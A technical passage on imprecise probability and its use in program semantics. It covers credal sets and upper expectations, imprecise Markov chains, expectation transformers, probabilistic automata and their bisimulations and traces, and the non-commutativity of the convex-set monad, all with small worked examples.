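A shorter list of properties, due to Peter Walley, appears in the work of de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur (2008), in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour*. It requires E to be subadditive and positively homogeneous, and E(f) to lie between the smallest and largest values of f. Monotonicity follows, because f ≤ g implies

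E(f) ≤ E(g) + E(f − g) ≤ E(g) + max(f − g) ≤ E(g).

A similar argument gives additivity for constants.

The first half of the theorem's proof starts from a credal set K, computes E and forms K_E. Every member of K belongs to K_E by the definition of E. Let q be a distribution outside K. Because K is closed and convex, a hyperplane strictly separates q from K. The coefficients of the hyperplane form a score f with Σ q(x)·f(x) > E(f), so q is not in K_E. Hence K_E = K.

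This step fails if K is not convex or not closed. The set {r, g} is not convex. Any hyperplane with r and g on one side also has every point between them on that side, so K_E contains the whole edge from r to g. The set of distributions with P(r) < ½ is not closed. Its members come arbitrarily close to distributions with P(r) = ½, so no hyperplane strictly separates the set from those distributions, and K_E contains them too.

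The second half starts from a rule E with the four properties and a score f. We have to find a p in K_E under which the expected value of f is exactly E(f). We can assume that E(f) = 0 by subtracting a constant from f.

1. Let U contain every score g with E(g) < 0. Subadditivity and homogeneity make U convex, and U contains every positive multiple of its members. The other two properties make E continuous, so U is open. The score f lies outside U.
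2. A hyperplane therefore separates f from U. This gives weights w(x) with Σ w(x)·g(x) < 0 for every g in U, and Σ w(x)·f(x) ≥ 0.
3. By monotonicity, U contains every score that is negative everywhere. The weights therefore cannot include a negative number and cannot all be 0. Dividing them by their sum gives a distribution p.
4. For any score g and any ε > 0, the score g − E(g) − ε lies in U. So the expected value of g under p is less than E(g) + ε for every ε > 0, which puts p in K_E.
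5. The expected value of f under p is then at most E(f) = 0, and by step 2 it is at least 0.

*Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2024) illustrates with a picture how an upper expectation determines a set of distributions. Suppose a component crashes with probability between 0 and ½, and let h be the score of a crash, with every other outcome scoring 0. If the crash probability is p, the expected score is p·h, which is a straight line through the origin when plotted against h. The upper expectation is the highest of these lines at each h, so it is ½h when h is positive and 0 when h is negative. The lines through the origin that never rise above this curve are exactly those with slopes from 0 to ½, so the curve determines the set.

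Walley arrived at the same functionals from betting. Researchers in imprecise probability often call them *previsions*, and *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020) describes two ways to read them. E(f) can be the maximum expected value of f over a set of distributions, or the lowest price at which a person would sell a ticket that pays f. In the second reading, subadditivity means that someone who would sell f for E(f) and g for E(g) should also sell both together for E(f) + E(g). Walley proved that the two readings lead to the same functionals.

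### Bounds on events carry less information

In the coin example, the segment and the quadrilateral give the same bounds on the probability of each colour. The probability of two colours together is 1 minus that of the third, so the two sets give the same bounds for every event.

The distributions that satisfy all these bounds are those with P(g) ≤ ½ and P(b) ≤ ½, and they form the quadrilateral. So an engineer who keeps the bounds for every event but discards the segment can recover only the quadrilateral.

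The score of 0 for red, 10 for green and −10 for blue does separate the two sets, because its expected value is always 0 on the segment but ranges over [−5, 5] on the quadrilateral.

For some sets, event bounds are enough. The quadrilateral arises from a random set, {r, g} or {r, b} with probability ½ each, followed by a free selection from that set. The lower probability of an event is then the total probability of the sets that lie inside it. Lower probabilities of this form are *belief functions*, and for them a formula of Gustave Choquet computes lower expectations from event bounds alone. If the score takes the values v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ, and P_* denotes lower probability, the lower expectation is

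v₁ + (v₂ − v₁)·P_*(f > v₁) + … + (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)·P_*(f > vₙ₋₁).

For the score above, the formula gives −10 + 10·P_*({r, g}) + 10·P_*({g}) = −10 + 5 + 0 = −5, which is correct for the quadrilateral. It also gives −5 for the segment, which has the same event bounds, but the segment's true value is 0.

Halpern and Pucella compare logics for stating such bounds. A logic of upper expectations and a logic of upper probabilities are equally expressive for belief functions and single distributions, but for sets of distributions the logic of upper expectations can express strictly more. Even so, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete in both logics, as it is for ordinary propositional logic.

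### Composition becomes nesting

Let K be a credal set on X, and let a second step take each x to a credal set on Y with upper expectation E_x. The composite from the monad of convex sets contains every average Σ μ(x)·ν_x, where μ comes from K and each ν_x comes from the set for x. For a score h on Y, its upper expectation is

max over μ and all ν_x of Σ μ(x)·(expected value of h under ν_x) = max over μ of Σ μ(x)·E_x(h).

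The equality holds because we can choose each ν_x separately and no weight μ(x) is negative, so the total is largest when every ν_x maximizes the expected value of h. The right-hand side is the upper expectation, over K, of the score that gives each x the value E_x(h). So we can compute the upper expectation of a two-step process by first taking the second step's upper expectation at each x, then taking the first step's upper expectation of the result.

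The machine is worn with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A sound machine never crashes, and a worn one crashes with probability at most ½. The upper probability of a crash is therefore 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, the same bound that came from listing the composite's four corners.

Goubault-Larrecq writes the whole monad in this form. The unit takes x to the functional h ↦ h(x). Flattening takes a functional 𝓕 that acts on functions assigning scores to functionals, and returns h ↦ 𝓕(F ↦ F(h)). The monad laws are almost immediate because nesting functions gives the same result however one groups them. One only has to check that the nested functional keeps the required properties, such as subadditivity. The inner inequality carries over because the outer functional is monotone.

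Nesting also inherits the assumption that the second step's choice can depend on the first step's result. In the coin example it therefore gives an upper bound of 5, which is exact for separate choices but loose for one shared choice.

### Imprecise Markov chains

A *Markov chain* is a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. For an ordinary chain, we can calculate an expected final score by starting at the end and averaging backwards, a method that de Cooman and colleagues trace to Christiaan Huygens in the seventeenth century. An *imprecise Markov chain* has a credal set of next-state distributions for each state x, so upper expectations replace the averages. If (Tf)(x) = E_x(f), the upper expectation of a score h after n steps is Tⁿh, evaluated at the present state. If the present state is uncertain, we take a final upper expectation over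 its credal set. This backward calculation is called the *law of iterated upper expectations*.

Suppose a running machine breaks within a day with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and a crew repairs a broken one within a day with probability between 0.5 and 0.8. "Broken" scores 1 and "running" scores 0. Each row of the table follows from the one before. For example, the value for a running machine two days ahead is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26.

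| Days ahead | Highest probability of "broken" if running today | If broken today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.305 |

Both columns approach 2/7, about 0.286. The corresponding lower probabilities approach 1/9, about 0.111. De Cooman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an imprecise chain with finitely many states converges to the same credal set wherever it starts. This result generalizes the Perron–Frobenius theorem for ordinary chains.

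The backward method also saves a lot of computation. Each of the two states has two extreme next-state distributions, so there are four extreme transition matrices per day and more than a million sequences of them over ten days. Working backwards takes one small maximization per state per day, or twenty in all.

What the result means depends on how the unknown probabilities behave. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, lists three readings:

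- Under *sensitivity analysis*, one unknown transition matrix applies at every step.
- Under *strong independence*, the matrix may change from step to step, but it cannot depend on the past beyond the present state.
- Under *epistemic irrelevance*, the next-state distribution may depend on the whole history.

The first reading can give much tighter bounds. Suppose a lamp is always off one minute after it is on, and switches on from off with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. It is off now, and we want the highest probability that it is on in two minutes. If p is fixed, the lamp must stay off for the first minute and then switch on, which has probability (1 − p)·p, at most ¼. If p may change, it can be 0 in the first minute and 1 in the second, so the highest probability is 1. The backward calculation also gives 1, which is a valid upper bound when p is fixed, but a loose one.

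If a score depends only on the final state, the other two readings give the same bounds, because each maximization depends only on the present state. The bounds can differ for scores that depend on the whole path. The backward calculation handles such scores by including the history in the state, and its result then matches the bounds under epistemic irrelevance.

Škulj also stresses that a model should specify its rows separately, so that the distribution for one state does not restrict the distribution for another. If we regard heads and tails as states, the coin with one shared choice violates this condition, which is why the bound of 5 is loose. Robust decision processes, in which a planner also selects actions, need a similar condition.

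### Calculating backwards through a program

Programs can use the same method. A *predicate transformer* starts from a condition on a program's final state and works out what must hold at the beginning to guarantee it. In the 1990s Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and colleagues in Oxford replaced the conditions with non-negative scores, which gave *expectation transformers*. For lower expectations, the rules are:

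- To go back through an assignment n := e, replace n by e in the score.
- To go back through two commands in sequence, start with the second.
- At a probabilistic choice, take the weighted average of the two branches.
- At an unknown choice, take the smaller value.

Consider a three-line program:

1. Set n to 0 or 1, by an unknown choice.
2. With probability ¾, add 1 to n.
3. Keep n or replace it with 2 − n, by an unknown choice.

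To find the lowest expected final value of n, we start with the score n and go up the program:

| Position | Rule | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | n | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Before line 3 | min(n, 2 − n) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Before line 2 | ¾·(value at n + 1) + ¼·(value at n) | ¾ | ¼ | not needed |

Before line 1, the value is min(¾, ¼) = ¼, whatever the initial value of n. An opponent who wants a small result should therefore begin with 1, the larger number, because it will probably become 2, which line 3 can turn into 0. The same calculation with maxima instead of minima gives 1¾, again without constructing a set of distributions.

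Reasoning backwards in this way loses no information about lower expectations. *Mixed powerdomains for probability and nondeterminism* (Keimel and Plotkin, 2016) proves that functions from initial states to suitable convex sets of distributions correspond exactly to the continuous transformers B of scores that are positively homogeneous and satisfy B(f + g) ≥ B(f) + B(g) and B(f + 1) ≤ B(f) + 1. The last condition is an inequality because a program may run forever and never reach a final state.

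### Infinite spaces and programs that may not stop

With infinitely many outcomes, the four properties no longer guarantee a set of ordinary distributions. For a bounded score f on the natural numbers, let E(f) be the limit superior of f(0), f(1), f(2), ..., which is the largest value that f keeps returning to or approaching. This E has all four properties, but it gives each number the upper probability 0. Any ordinary distribution whose expectations never exceed E would therefore have to give every number probability 0, which is impossible.

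Walley's theory can keep the correspondence because it allows probabilities that are additive only for finitely many events at a time. Another solution is to require continuity: if scores f₀, f₁, f₂, … rise to f, then E(f₀), E(f₁), E(f₂), … must rise to E(f). The limit superior violates this. If fₖ is 1 on the numbers up to k and 0 elsewhere, E(fₖ) is always 0, but the scores rise to the constant score 1, whose value is 1. Continuity also lets us calculate with loops. If a program tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the probability that it has finished within k tosses is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so by continuity the probability that it eventually finishes is 1.

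In a compact metric space, such as a closed interval, countably many scores suffice to determine a credal set. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2026) characterizes the sequences of numbers that can be the upper expectations of a suitable countable family of scores, and gives a formula that recovers the credal set from such a sequence.

For programs, Goubault-Larrecq defines a *prevision* as a continuous, positively homogeneous functional on non-negative scores, which may also take the value infinity. Because scores cannot be negative, the formula −E(−f) no longer converts upper expectations into lower ones, and this leads to three versions. The *demonic* version keeps the lower expectation, which satisfies F(f + g) ≥ F(f) + F(g). The *angelic* version keeps the upper expectation, which satisfies the reverse inequality. The combined version,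 a *fork*, keeps both expectations.

The difference is easy to see for programs that either return "ok", with score h, or run forever, with score 0:

| Version | Always runs forever | Unknown choice between the two | Always returns "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonic | 0 | 0 | h |
| Angelic | 0 | h | h |
| Combined | (0, 0) | (0, h) | (h, h) |

A program that may run forever is equivalent to one that always does in the demonic version, and to one that always returns in the angelic version. Keimel and Plotkin obtain the three versions from the laws for mixed choice by adding an order on values and a constant for a program that never stops. An extra option can only lower a value in the demonic version (x ⊕ y ≤ x) and can only raise it in the angelic version (x ≤ x ⊕ y), while the combined version assumes neither inequality.

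The names "angelic" and "demonic" can mislead a safety analyst. The highest probability of a crash is an upper expectation, so it belongs to the angelic version, even though a crash is undesirable. The demonic version gives the lowest probability of finishing safely, and subtracting this from 1 gives the highest probability that the program either crashes or never finishes. This literature also often calls the demonic construction "upper" and the angelic one "lower", even though upper expectations belong to the angelic version.

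The two halves of a fork must also fit together. Writing F⁻ for the lower functional and F⁺ for the upper one, *Walley's condition* is

F⁻(f + g) ≤ F⁻(f) + F⁺(g) ≤ F⁺(f + g).

The first inequality holds for any single set of distributions, because the expectation of g under the distribution that minimizes the expectation of f is at most F⁺(g). Requiring only F⁻ ≤ F⁺ would be too weak. Suppose there are two outcomes, x and y, and F⁻ comes from the distributions with P(x) ≤ ½ while F⁺ comes from those with P(x) ≥ ½. Both sets contain the distribution with P(x) = ½, so F⁻ ≤ F⁺. But the lowest probability of x is then 0 and the highest probability of y is ½, although for a single set these two numbers must sum to 1.

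The demonic version needs the fewest assumptions here too. *Just Previsions* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2026) summarizes earlier theorems showing that demonic functionals correspond to convex compact sets on every topological space, with continuous maps in both directions. The sets must be closed upwards: if a set contains a distribution, it also contains any other that assigns at least as much probability to every open set. The angelic correspondence requires a condition that all locally compact spaces meet. Goubault-Larrecq revised this condition after finding that the proof of a lemma published in 2017 was wrong. The repaired lemma is slightly less general, but the correction does not appear to affect any later paper. For the combined version, Keimel and Plotkin prove the correspondence on coherent domains, which are ordered spaces of partial results with an extra compactness condition.

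Functionals can also describe two parties with opposite aims. Suppose a designer may pick outcome c or let an opponent choose between a and b. The best score that the designer can guarantee is

F(h) = max(h(c), min(h(a), h(b))).

This functional is monotone and positively homogeneous, but it is neither subadditive nor superadditive, so no single convex set represents it as an upper or lower expectation. Goubault-Larrecq proves that every prevision, on any topological space, is an infimum of angelic previsions. Here F(h) is the smaller of max(h(c), h(a)) and max(h(c), h(b)). Such functionals still compose by nesting, even though no monotone weak distributive law swaps two layers of convex sets.

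## Probabilistic automata, combined transitions and bisimulation

An imprecise Markov chain has one credal set of next-state distributions for each state. If the system has to interact with others, the model must also record what others can observe of each step, such as a request or an alarm. Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced such a model, the *probabilistic automaton*, in 1994. It has a set S of states, a set L of labels, and steps of the form s –a→ μ, where s is a state, a is a label and μ is a distribution on S. In state s, the system chooses nondeterministically among the available steps, shows the chosen step's label, and draws its next state from that step's distribution.

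A state in a probabilistic automaton may have several steps with the same label. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in planning, the state and the action determine a single distribution. If we treat actions as labels, such a process is a probabilistic automaton with at most one step per state and label, so only chance remains once the action is fixed. In a general probabilistic automaton, an unknown choice between steps with that label may also remain. *Alternating models* also combine nondeterminism and probability, but some of their states have only nondeterministic choices and others only probabilistic ones. They therefore have an intermediate state between the nondeterministic choice and the random outcome, which a probabilistic automaton does not.

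### Schedulers and combined transitions

A scheduler for a probabilistic automaton looks at the states and labels so far and either stops or selects the next step, possibly at random. If it randomizes among steps with the same label, the result is a *combined transition*. If s has steps s –a→ μᵢ and the scheduler selects them with probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1, the combined transition has label a and leads to Σ pᵢμᵢ. The combined transitions from s with label a therefore form the convex hull of its ordinary steps with that label. A scheduler may also randomize between different labels, but this does not produce a combined transition, because an observer would see which label occurred.

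Segala argued that schedulers should be allowed to randomize. Mio (2013), in *Upper-Expectation Bisimilarity and Real-valued Modal Logics*, gives the example of an operating system that uses random choices to share processor time fairly.

### Strong and convex bisimulation

An engineer who wants to replace one component with another needs to know when two states behave alike. The classical criterion is *bisimulation*, which requires each state to match every step of the other, with matching steps leading to equivalent states. For probabilistic automata, an equivalence relation E on states is a *strong bisimulation* if, whenever E relates s to t and s –a→ μ, there is a step t –a→ ν such that μ and ν give the same total probability to every class of E. Two states are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation relates them.

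Segala's *strong probabilistic bisimulation* is the same except that the matching transition from t may be a combined transition. Many authors call it *convex bisimulation*. This name is less ambiguous, because *The Power of Convex Algebras* (Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova, 2017) uses "strong probabilistic bisimilarity" for the version without combined transitions.

The two relations differ in the following example. Let x be a state that can beep and y a state that can do nothing. State s can step to x or to y, both with label a. State t has the same two steps and a third, also labelled a, to ½x + ½y.

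- No strong bisimulation relates s and t. After t's third step a beep is possible with probability ½, but after a step from s this probability is either 0 or 1.
- A convex bisimulation relates them, because s can answer the third step by choosing between its own two steps with a fair coin.

The convexity law, x ⊕ y = x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +_½ y), expresses the same fact. Strong bisimulation compares sets of distributions, while convex bisimulation compares their convex hulls. For a Markov decision process, each of these sets has at most one member, so the two relations agree.

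Taking convex hulls does not change worst-case probabilities. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability of reaching some target states within n steps. It is always 1 for a target state. For any other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₙ₊₁(s) = max { Σ μ(u)·Vₙ(u) : s –a→ μ for some label a },

or 0 if s has no steps. A combined transition adds to this list only a weighted average of numbers that are already there, so the maximum stays the same. By induction every Vₙ stays the same, and so does the limit, which is the highest probability of ever reaching a target. The argument for minimum probabilities is similar. For instance, if an error follows x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.3, the third step from t leads to an error with probability 0.6. The bounds are 0.3 and 0.9 from both s and t.

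### Which experiments can tell two states apart

Randomizing schedulers are a reason to treat convex bisimilar states as equivalent. Mio asks the opposite question: why should anyone distinguish two states that are not convex bisimilar? He imagines an experimenter who presses a button many times and notes the resulting state each time. In his example, two states share the steps μ₁ and μ₂, but only one of them has the step μ₃. The three possible results score 60, 0 and 50:

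| Step | Probability of score 60 | Probability of score 0 | Probability of score 50 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 38 |
| μ₂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 35 |
| μ₃ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 39 |

For every event, the probability under μ₃ lies between those under μ₁ and μ₂, so an experimenter who only counts how often events occur finds the same bounds for both states. But an experimenter who averages scores can get an average of 39 from one state and at most 38 from the other.

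This leads to *upper-expectation bisimulation*. It requires that, for each label, every score that gives equivalent states the same value has the same upper expectation in related states. By the duality between credal sets and upper expectations, this means that the closed convex hulls of their sets of distributions match. Mio proves that, for automata with finitely many states, upper-expectation and convex bisimilarity coincide whenever each state's set of distributions is closed, which is always true if each state has finitely many steps.

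Two states with infinitely many steps can have the same upper expectations without matching each other's combined transitions. Suppose one state can step to (1/n)x + (1 − 1/n)y for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and another has these steps and also one to y. Their upper expectations all agree, but the first state has no combined transition that matches the step to y.

### Logics for the two relations

Mio also describes the experiments by formulas. The formulas of his *Riesz modal logic* are scores on states, built from the constant 1 by addition, multiplication by rational numbers, maxima and an operator ◇. The value of ◇φ at a state is the upper expectation of φ after one step. Two states of a finite automaton are upper-expectation bisimilar exactly when every formula has the same value at both. If the states are bisimilar, an induction on the formula shows that the values agree. For the converse, suppose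 every formula has the same value at both states. Formulas can approximate any score that is equal at states where all formulas agree. If such a score f had different upper expectations after one step from the two states, so would a formula φ close enough to f. Then ◇φ would have different values at the two states, which contradicts the assumption.

Each formula of this logic looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus* (2015) studies a logic with least and greatest fixed points, which can describe what happens eventually. For example, the highest probability of ever reaching a target is the least solution v of

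v = max(target, ◇v),

where "target" is 1 on target states and 0 elsewhere. This logic can encode PCTL, a temporal logic that model checkers such as PRISM use. A typical PCTL property is that the probability of an error is at most 1% under every scheduler. Mio proves that formulas with fixed points have the same value at upper-expectation bisimilar states, so PCTL properties cannot separate such states either.

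The relations form a scale, from the most to the least demanding, for automata with finitely many states and steps:

| Relation | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Strong bisimilarity | the individual steps |
| Convex and upper-expectation bisimilarity | the bounds on every score |
| Equivalence in PCTL*, an extension of PCTL | the answers to all PCTL* properties |
| Upper-probability bisimilarity | the bounds on the probability of each event after one step |

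Each relation in the table is strictly stronger than the one below it. For instance, PCTL* cannot separate the two states in Mio's scoring example. Upper-probability bisimilarity is too weak for verification because it can treat states with different PCTL properties as equivalent. Strong bisimilarity is too strong, since it can separate states that have the same PCTL properties.

A logic can also measure how far apart two states are. If none of its connectives can magnify a difference, the largest difference, over all formulas, between a formula's values at the two states gives a behavioural version of the Hausdorff–Kantorovich distance. Such a logic cannot encode PCTL, where a tiny change in a probability can make a true property false.

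### Distributions as states

Bisimulation between states depends on when a coin is tossed. Consider two patrols that each guard one of two doors:

- The *early* patrol tosses a fair coin at the start. It has the step e –start→ ½e₁ + ½e₂, followed by e₁ –arrive→ L or e₂ –arrive→ R.
- The *late* patrol tosses the coin on arrival. It has the steps d –start→ m and m –arrive→ ½L + ½R.

In L the patrol shows the label "guard left", and in R it shows "guard right". The patrols are not convex bisimilar, because m leads to each door with probability ½, while e₁ and e₂ each lead to one door for certain. But someone who watches either patrol alone sees the same labels with the same probabilities.

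To capture this, one can use the automaton's *belief-state transformer*, whose states are distributions over the automaton's states. A distribution Σ pᵢsᵢ can step with label a to Σ pᵢξᵢ whenever each sᵢ has a combined transition with label a to ξᵢ. The probabilities are now part of the states, so ordinary bisimulation applies, and two distributions that it relates are called *distribution bisimilar*. The patrols are distribution bisimilar, since ½e₁ + ½e₂ and m both step to ½L + ½R.

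Researchers had used belief-state transformers for years before Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova explained where they come from. A standard method turns a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one whose states are sets. The corresponding method for probabilistic automata would need a distributive law between sets and distributions, which Plotkin's argument rules out. Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova therefore constructed a powerset of convex subsets for convex algebras directly. They proved that this construction turns the automaton into the expected transformer, and that distribution bisimilarity is the natural equivalence for the result.

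*Combining Weak Distributive Laws* (Goy and Petrişan, 2020) replaces much of this manual work with the weak distributive law between sets and distributions. An automaton also has labels, which do not form a monad, so the paper extends weak laws to constructions without a unit or flattening. The only axiom left is then the flattening axiom of the remaining monad.

In the belief-state transformer, a distribution has no step labelled a if any state with positive probability has none. Sokolova and Woracek note that definitions of distribution bisimilarity differ on this point. Like the black-hole law, this rule can hide a possible crash. If a machine is about to crash but has a small probability of being switched off, the distribution has no steps at all. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving the switched-off state a loop for every label.

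### Finite proofs about infinitely many distributions

Even a small automaton has infinitely many distributions, so a bisimulation between them may have to be infinite. Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova give an example with a single label, in which x₂ and y₂ repeat forever and x₃ and y₃ are stuck. The remaining states have two steps each:

- x₁ goes to ½x₁ + ½x₂ or to ½x₃ + ½x₂.
- y₁ goes to ½y₁ + ½y₂ or to y₃.

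To show that x₁ is equivalent to ½y₁ + ½y₂, we have to follow the steps of both. If we always take the first option, x₁ leads to ½x₁ + ½x₂, then ¼x₁ + ¾x₂, and so on, while ½y₁ + ½y₂ leads to ¼y₁ + ¾y₂, then ⅛y₁ + ⅞y₂, and so on. An ordinary bisimulation must contain all of these infinitely many pairs of distributions.

*Bisimulation up to convex hull* allows a proof to stop once a new pair is a weighted average of pairs already listed. Here three pairs are enough: (x₁, ½y₁ + ½y₂), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃). The first options from x₁ and ½y₁ + ½y₂ lead to

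½x₁ + ½x₂ and ¼y₁ + ¾y₂ = ½(½y₁ + ½y₂) + ½y₂,

which is the average of the first two pairs. The second options lead to ½x₃ + ½x₂ and ½y₃ + ½y₂, the average of the last two. Any random mixture of the options again gives averages of listed pairs, so the proof is complete.

Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova prove that this shortcut is sound. They also prove that, for an automaton with finitely many states, any two distribution bisimilar distributions have a finite proof of this kind, provided the proof may also use symmetry and chains of equivalent pairs. The result relies on an earlier theorem of Sokolova and Woracek that finitely many pairs generate the entire equivalence. The result does not provide a way to find these pairs, although other researchers had already given algorithms that decide distribution bisimilarity. Goy and Petrişan later derived the soundness of the shortcut from the weak law.

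### One small determinisation

The belief-state transformer still has a choice of steps for each label. *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, 2018) removes this choice too by using convex sets of distributions as states. For each label a, let f(s) be the convex set of distributions that state s can reach with a. A convex set K then moves to f*(K), the Kleisli composite in the monad that comes from the weak law. Every sequence of labels therefore leads to exactly one convex set.

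In practice one can calculate with expressions. A state without a step for the given label moves to ★, and ★ always moves to itself. If S moves to S′ and T moves to T′ under the same label, then S ⊕ T moves to S′ ⊕ T′, and S +ₚ T moves to S′ +ₚ T′. In the running example of Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, the only steps that do not lead to ★ are:

- x –a→ x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃)
- x₁ –b→ x +_½ x₃
- x₂ –b→ x₃
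- x₂ –c→ x

To find the probability that the system can perform a given sequence, score every ordinary state 1 and ★ 0, and evaluate the final expression with weighted averages for +ₚ and with maxima (for the highest probability) or minima (for the lowest) for ⊕. Starting from x, this gives:

| Sequence | Expression reached | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃) | 1 | 1 |
| ab | (x +_½ x₃) ⊕ (x₃ +_½ ★) | ½ | 1 |
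| ac | ★ ⊕ (x +_½ ★) | 0 | ½ |
| aba | ((x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃)) +_½ ★) ⊕ ★ | 0 | ½ |

*May trace* equivalence compares the highest probabilities, *must trace* equivalence compares the lowest, and *may-must trace* equivalence compares both. For termination, written ★, may trace equivalence uses the law x ⊕ ★ = x, must trace equivalence uses x ⊕ ★ = ★, and may-must trace equivalence needs no law. None of the three uses the black-hole law, so in x +_½ ★ the system is still running with probability ½.

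Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli prove that these numbers are the maximum and minimum over all schedulers, if the tester chooses the labels and the scheduler chooses only among steps with the same label. Many earlier definitions also let the scheduler choose the labels. This does not change the maximum probability, but it can lower the minimum, because the scheduler can avoid the tested label. Convex bisimilar states have the same may and must traces. Proofs of trace equivalence can use shortcuts based on both ⊕ and +ₚ.

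### Traces that a strategy can force

The bounds for different sequences may come from different schedulers. In the example, the sequence ab has probability 1 only if the scheduler picks x₁ first, while ac has probability ½ only if it picks the other option. No single scheduler attains both values, but a table of bounds does not show this.

Plummer and Cîrstea (2025), in *Traces via Strategies in Two-Player Games*, keep the complete outcome of each strategy. In their games, a controller picks a move and the environment responds. Each response produces an observation and either leads to a new state or ends the game. If the environment responds at random, the trace semantics of a state is a set of distributions over finished sequences of observations. They prove that a distribution belongs to this set exactly when some strategy of the controller produces it and always finishes the game. The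 set is convex because strategies may randomize. If the environment's responses are nondeterministic, the trace semantics uses sets of sequences instead of distributions, and each set contains every sequence that may occur under one strategy.

A least fixed-point calculation gives these outcomes, which could help design controllers automatically. But the distributions have finite support, so the theorem does not cover a strategy that tosses a coin until it lands heads. Such a strategy finishes with probability 1 but has infinitely many possible outcomes.

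The construction also requires a suitable monad. Bonchi and Santamaria had presented their monad of convex sets of weighted sums as suitable for traces, but Plummer and Cîrstea found that it violates a required condition. If the second of two steps has no possible results, the two steps combined should have none either. The empty sum breaks this condition because it contains no outcome to which the second step could apply, so it remains unchanged. Distributions avoid the problem because they always have at least one outcome.

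### Equal traces can differ in parallel

Once a scheduler has made every choice, including the choice of labels, the automaton assigns a probability to each sequence of labels, which Segala called a *trace distribution*. Two automata with the same set of trace distributions look identical to an observer when each runs alone, but their sets may differ when each runs alongside the same third system. Segala pointed out this problem in the 1990s, and the patrols can illustrate it.

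Suppose an intruder wants to enter through the unguarded door. A *committed* intruder makes an unknown choice at "start" and moves to one of two states, one where it can only go left and one where it can only go right. A *flexible* intruder moves to a single state from which it can go either way. On their own, the two have the same trace distributions. In both cases, the four possible sequences are nothing, "start", "start, go left" and "start, go right", and a scheduler can give them any probabilities that add up to 1.

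Now let an intruder and a patrol run in parallel. They perform "start" together, each drawing its own next state independently, and take all other steps separately. The intruder succeeds if it goes to a door before the patrol arrives and the patrol then guards the other one. The highest probabilities of success are:

| | Early patrol | Late patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Committed intruder | ½ | ½ |
| Flexible intruder | 1 | ½ |

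With the early patrol and the flexible intruder, the scheduler can use the result of the coin toss to send the intruder to the other door. The committed intruder chooses at the moment of the toss, so its choice cannot depend on the result. The late patrol tosses its coin only after the intruder has gone to a door. An engineer who verified the system with a committed intruder and then relied on equal trace distributions would report a risk of ½ when the true risk is 1.

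The table also shows a weakness of distribution bisimilarity. The two patrols are distribution bisimilar, but replacing the late one with the early one raises the flexible intruder's chance from ½ to 1. The chance would remain ½ if the scheduler could not see the patrol's coin.

Convex bisimilarity distinguishes the two patrols. It also distinguishes the two intruders, because after "start" the flexible one can go to either door while the committed one can go to only one. Mio proves that parallel composition preserves upper-expectation bisimilarity, so for finite automata it also preserves convex bisimilarity.

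The main case of the proof is a step that both components take together. Let s and s′ be equivalent states, and suppose that their partner moves according to a distribution ν. Any score f on pairs of states gives a score on the first component alone,

g(u) = Σ ν(v)·f(u, v),

which averages over the partner's next state v. If f respects the equivalence, so does g, and therefore g has the same upper expectation from s as from s′. Taking the maximum over the partner's possible steps gives the same result for f. The argument extends to a wide family of operators for building systems from parts, including nearly all those in practical use.

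## Why convex sets have no single parallel composition

Automata that take a step together draw their next states independently. When the distributions are known, the obvious way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities. Credal sets can reasonably be combined in several ways, depending on how the unknown parts of the components may be related. The monad of convex sets gives two of these combinations, one for each order in which the components run.

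### What a dataflow diagram assumes

Engineers often draw a model as a *dataflow diagram*, with a box for each step and a wire from each result to the steps that use it. The diagram does not show the order of steps that no wire connects, so its meaning must not depend on that order. Liell-Cock and Staton state this requirement as equations between programs. The notation "x ← t; u" means the program that runs t, calls the result x, and then runs u.

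- *Reordering*: x ← t; y ← u; v equals y ← u; x ← t; v, if neither t nor u uses the other's result.
- *Deletion*: x ← t; u equals u, if u does not use x.
- *Hoisting*: "if b then (x ← t; u) else (x ← t; v)" equals "x ← t; if b then u else v", if b does not use x.

A monad that satisfies the reordering rule is *commutative*, and one that satisfies the deletion rule is *affine*. Hoisting, which is part of the ordinary logic of if-statements, holds for every monad on sets.

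Distributions and non-empty sets each satisfy all three rules. For distributions, the reordering rule holds because a sum over x and y is the same in either order. Steps that overwrite a stored value violate this rule, but tossing a coin and drawing from an urn overwrite nothing, so one would expect all three rules to hold when a program does both.

### How one urn becomes two

These rules do not all hold for convex sets. Liell-Cock and Staton start from the coin example with one shared unknown choice and use only these rules to turn it into the version with two separate choices. In the table, "draw" means an unknown choice between true and false, and z is the fair coin. The last column gives the set that the monad of convex sets assigns to each program.

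| | Program | Rule | Convex set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw x; toss z; on heads return r if x, else g; on tails return r if x, else b | (start) | segment |
| 2 | Toss z; draw x; continue as in 1 | reordering | quadrilateral |
| 3 | Toss z; on heads draw x and return r if x, else g; on tails draw x and return r if x, else b | hoisting, in reverse | quadrilateral |
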